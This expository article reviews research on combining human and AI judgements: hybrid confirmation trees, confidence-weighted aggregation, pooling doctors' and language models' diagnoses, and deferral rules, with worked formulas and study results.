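Advice improves decisions only if people can tell when to follow it. An alternative is to collect the person's answer and the AI's answer separately and combine them by a fixed rule. Tschandl and colleagues averaged their network's probabilities with a group's diagnoses, and the result was more accurate than either alone.

Keeping the answers separate also prevents people from relying on the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

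### A second person breaks the tie

*Beyond AI advice* compares advice with the hybrid confirmation tree, which works like this for a question with two options:

1. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, that answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers independently, and that answer is final.

If all errors are independent and both people have accuracy pH, the tree's accuracy is:

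accuracy = pH × pAI + pH × (1 − pAI) × pH + (1 − pH) × pAI × pH

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. With a human accuracy of 0.7 and an AI accuracy of 0.8, the terms are 56%, 9.8% and 16.8%, for a total of about 83%. The AI alone would score 80%, and a person with advice would score about 75% at the pooled rates of 34% and 80%. In 6% of cases, the first person and the AI agree on the wrong answer, and no one reviews it.

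The researchers tested the tree in a simulation, using the same ten datasets that gave those pooled rates, which contain 41,809 decisions. For each case, they paired up people who had answered without AI, worked out what the tree would have decided for every pair, and compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had received AI advice.

The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The smallest gain, on beer reviews, could easily be due to chance. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). But the tree did worse than advice when the AI was wrong.

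| | Advice | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Right after a disagreement, AI right | 34% | 71% |
| Right after a disagreement, AI wrong | 80% | 47% |
| Tree's accuracy compared with advice, all cases with AI right | – | +10.4 points |
| Tree's accuracy compared with advice, all cases with AI wrong | – | −11.9 points |

The second person sides with the AI more often than people who answered before seeing the advice, whether the AI is right or wrong, because the second person has no earlier answer to defend. At these rates, the tree outperforms advice whenever the AI is right on more than about 53% of cases, and these AIs were right on 77%.

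The 47% also shows that errors were not independent, since the second person often got the same cases wrong as the AI. If the tie-breaker is right 71% of the time when the AI is right and 47% when it is wrong, the accuracy in the example falls from 83% to just under 80%. That is about four points better than advice, close to the measured gain, but no better than the AI alone.

The tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The AI advice it was compared with involved only one person per case, so some of the gain reflects extra labour. People might also behave differently in a live system. A tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed, and the first person might take less care knowing that an AI was also checking.

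The tree's results depend heavily on how accurate the tie-breaker is. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the researchers sorted people into thirds by unaided accuracy. With a tie-breaker from the top third, first judges from the bottom third did 17 points better in the tree than with advice. With a tie-breaker from the bottom third, first judges at every level did one to three points worse in the tree. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors read every case and senior doctors settle the disagreements.

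The researchers also compared the tree with 16 forms of explained advice. It was more accurate than 11 of them, about level with two and less accurate than three. In three of the 11 wins, people saw highlighted words or example reviews but never the AI's answer, which makes those wins less impressive. All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and a human tie-breaker was little better than chance. The largest loss, six points, was to advice that stated how accurate the AI was.

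### Cheaper than a vote, less accurate than the AI

The tree looks better as a replacement for a panel of people. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a majority vote in which a third person answers only if the first two disagree. If each person is 70% accurate, the vote is right 78% of the time and needs an average of 2.42 people per case. Replacing one person with an AI that is 80% accurate gives the tree, which is right 83% of the time and needs an average of 1.38 people.

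Berger and colleagues tested this on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The tree beat the three-person vote on all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, while using 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It also beat votes by 15 people, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on every dataset.

The accuracy formula helps explain why. The tree overrules the AI only when two people independently oppose it, so it beats the AI alone only if two human votes are stronger evidence than the AI's one:

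(pH / (1 − pH))² > pAI / (1 − pAI)

| Accuracy of each person | The tree beats the AI alone if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

These limits assume independent errors. When two people tend to make the same mistake, their agreement is weaker evidence and the limits are lower. In five of the six datasets, two people's answers were more alike than a person's and the AI's. In the sixth, the rearrest data, the AI was only slightly more accurate than individual people, and the tree still did worse than the AI.

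Berger and colleagues' main reason for using the tree anyway is accountability. At least one person has independently reached each final answer, and in medicine or the courts a fully automated decision may be unlawful or unacceptable to the public. The tree also lets an organisation choose which errors to avoid. For example, it can set the AI to flag cancer even at a low probability, and two people must then judge a lesion harmless to overrule the flag. This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms.

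### Weighting answers by confidence

The tree gives a hesitant answer as much weight as a confident one. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, combined answers with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For a choice between A and B, it works as follows:

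1. Each member of the team, human or machine, chooses an option and gives a confidence.
2. Each answer becomes a number, x. Its size is the confidence, and it is positive for A and negative for B.
3. Each number is multiplied by that member's weight, β, and the results are added up. The weights come from earlier cases with known answers, and are larger for members whose confident answers were more often right.
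4. A formula converts the total into the probability that A is right.

probability of A = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + βH × xH + βM × xM))

Here H is the human, M is the machine, and β₀ corrects for any general lean towards one option. Suppose that β₀ is 0, the person's weight is 1.5 and the AI's is 3. The person chooses A with confidence 0.8, and the AI chooses B with confidence 0.3. The total is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, so the probability of A is 57% and the team chooses A. If the AI's confidence were 0.6, the total would be −0.6 and the probability of A would fall to 35%. Each extra team member adds a term.

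Yáñez and colleagues first tested the method on heavily distorted photographs of everyday objects. They used existing answers from 145 people and five image networks from the 2010s, most of which were more accurate than the people. Adding a person improved every team of one or two networks. But the human-machine teams did just as well when the method ignored confidence and took a plain weighted vote.

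Confidence mattered more in the second test, which used BrainBench, a set of questions about neuroscience results. Each question shows two versions of a published abstract, one with its findings altered, and asks which is genuine. The researchers had 503 answers from 171 neuroscientists. The AI answers came from three sizes of Llama 2, an LLM that Meta released in 2023. Each model's answer was the version whose wording it gave the higher probability, and its confidence was the size of the difference.

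The neuroscientists were right about 70% of the time, less often than the models. They were right 82% of the time when they rated their confidence as high and 63% when they rated it as low. Adding a person improved every team of models, but without the confidence ratings, teams with a person were no longer reliably better than teams of models alone.

Yáñez and colleagues' choice of questions and models made a human contribution easier to find. They chose questions on which the gap between experts and models was relatively small, and left out the best models for the task because people might have nothing to add to a vastly better model. Their significance tests also treat overlapping teams as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

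### Pooling doctors and language models

Diagnosis usually has far more than two possible answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used data from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on written cases. The study covered 2,133 cases and 40,762 sets of diagnoses from doctors, more than half of whom were still in training. Five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five diagnoses for every case.

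Software first matched the free-text answers to a standard medical vocabulary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" counted as the same diagnosis. Each diagnosis then received points for its rank on each list (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third), weighted according to the past accuracy of whoever had listed it. Each LLM had its own weight, and all doctors shared one.

In an invented example, a doctor with a weight of 1 lists a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second. An LLM with a weight of 1.5 lists pneumonia first and the clot third. Pneumonia gets 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 points and the clot gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so pneumonia ranks first in the pooled list.

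Four of the five LLMs were more accurate than the average doctor, but adding one doctor's answers improved every LLM's results, and adding more doctors improved them further. The next table shows how often LLMs and doctors each left the right diagnosis off their lists, and how often the other included it in those cases.

| Who missed the diagnosis | Share of cases missed | Share of those that others named |
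|---|---|---|
| One LLM | 34% to 54%, depending on the model | 30% to 38% by one doctor, 55% to 65% by five doctors |
| One doctor | 49% | 31% to 51% by one LLM |
| Five doctors together | 22% | 17% to 32% by one LLM |

Pooling works well here because wrong answers tend to differ, as they did among voters in the medical quiz. A doctor and an LLM choosing from tens of thousands of disorders seldom pick the same wrong one, so a diagnosis on both lists is more likely to be right.

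The comparison slightly favours the LLMs, since they always listed five diagnoses while a doctor could stop at one. More importantly, adding a doctor helped the best LLM least, and all five models are now old. Zöller and colleagues also expect smaller gains in real clinics, because the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones. No doctor saw the pooled list, so the study doesn't measure whether it would improve an actual decision.

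### Sending only some cases to people

Pooling requires a person to answer every case. With a confidence threshold, the AI decides alone when its confidence is above a set level and a person decides the rest, which saves most of that work. Cohen and colleagues calculated a rule of this kind for the RAVEN puzzles.

Jain and colleagues found that dividing fact-checks between people and the AI according to the AI's confidence gave better results than using only the AI or only people. Unaided raters were more accurate than the AI on sentences where the AI had low confidence. Giving people only those sentences, about 15% of the total, would raise overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

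Sending a case to a person only when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold has two weaknesses. The rule doesn't account for whether the person would do better on those cases, and it never sends them an error that the AI made confidently. Learning to defer is meant to fix both. Developers collect cases with a human answer, an AI answer and a known right answer, then train a system to predict whether to trust the person or the AI on a new case.

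Suppose an AI reads X-rays with 90% confidence on both adults and children, but is right on 90% of the adults and only 60% of the children. A doctor is right on 80% of both. A rule that accepts the AI's answer whenever its confidence is above 85% would leave every X-ray to the AI. A system that learned from past results would send the children's X-rays to the doctor, raising accuracy on them from 60% to 80%. This works only if the cases the AI gets wrong have something recognisable in common.

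### Weaker judges and stronger models

Recent tests suggest that people who perform worse than the AI still correctly answer some questions it gets wrong, but that the available rules seldom identify those cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. For the study by Shi and colleagues, the comparison here is with Claude Sonnet. "Perfect choice" in the table means always picking the right answer when either the person or the AI has it.

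| | *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority or most common answer) | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People right, AI wrong | 8.9% of items | 12.7% of items |
| Perfect choice | About 78% | 78.0% |
| Tested rules | 69.3% at best | On average 0.3 points below the better of the two |

The 69.3% came from rules that used the person's answer only when the AI's confidence was low. Some versions also required the person to be confident. The rules left at least 93% of items to the AI. The gain of 0.4 points is about four of the 952 test items, and the study was far too small to rule out chance.

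Shi and colleagues tried many more rules. Some compared the two confidences directly, some used a threshold, and some learned to predict from both confidences whether the human and the AI were each right. The average of −0.3 points covers 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, using the rule that did best on the test items for each combination. Choosing rules this way overstates the method's performance, yet there was still no gain on average. Training a system on the internal activity of Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, gave no consistent improvement either.

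The rules failed largely because confidence only weakly indicated whether an answer was right. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, and agreement among the three human raters had an AUC of 0.64. Improving the calibration of these figures did not necessarily improve the separation.

People were still a more useful second opinion than another AI. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Choosing perfectly between a model and the human raters would have given the right answer on 78% to 79% of the held-out items, versus 75% for choosing perfectly between the two models.

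But the researchers also picked tasks that left people room to contribute. They considered more than 40 sets of questions and kept only those on which the AI they used for screening scored below 70%. They often rejected a set because models were already close to perfect, so even always choosing correctly between the human and AI answers could add little.

Two forecasting studies reached similar conclusions. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), experts and models predicted how business ventures would turn out. Combining the best human's predictions with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than Gemini alone, and no other pairing of a human with an LLM showed a benefit. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) works out how human and model errors must be related for a combination to beat both. Current models did not meet those conditions on a range of forecasting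 benchmarks, and prompting them to err differently from people had little effect.

Most of the people in the two studies in the table were online workers, so specialists might add more. People did comparatively well at spotting deception. On Hidden Agenda, a set of questions from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, they were right 83.3% of the time and GPT-5-mini 81.7%. The two tended to miss different things, with people detecting attempts at social manipulation and the model detecting technical threats. But on the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at showing which of its answers were wrong, so a rule based on that confidence would not help decide when to ask a person.
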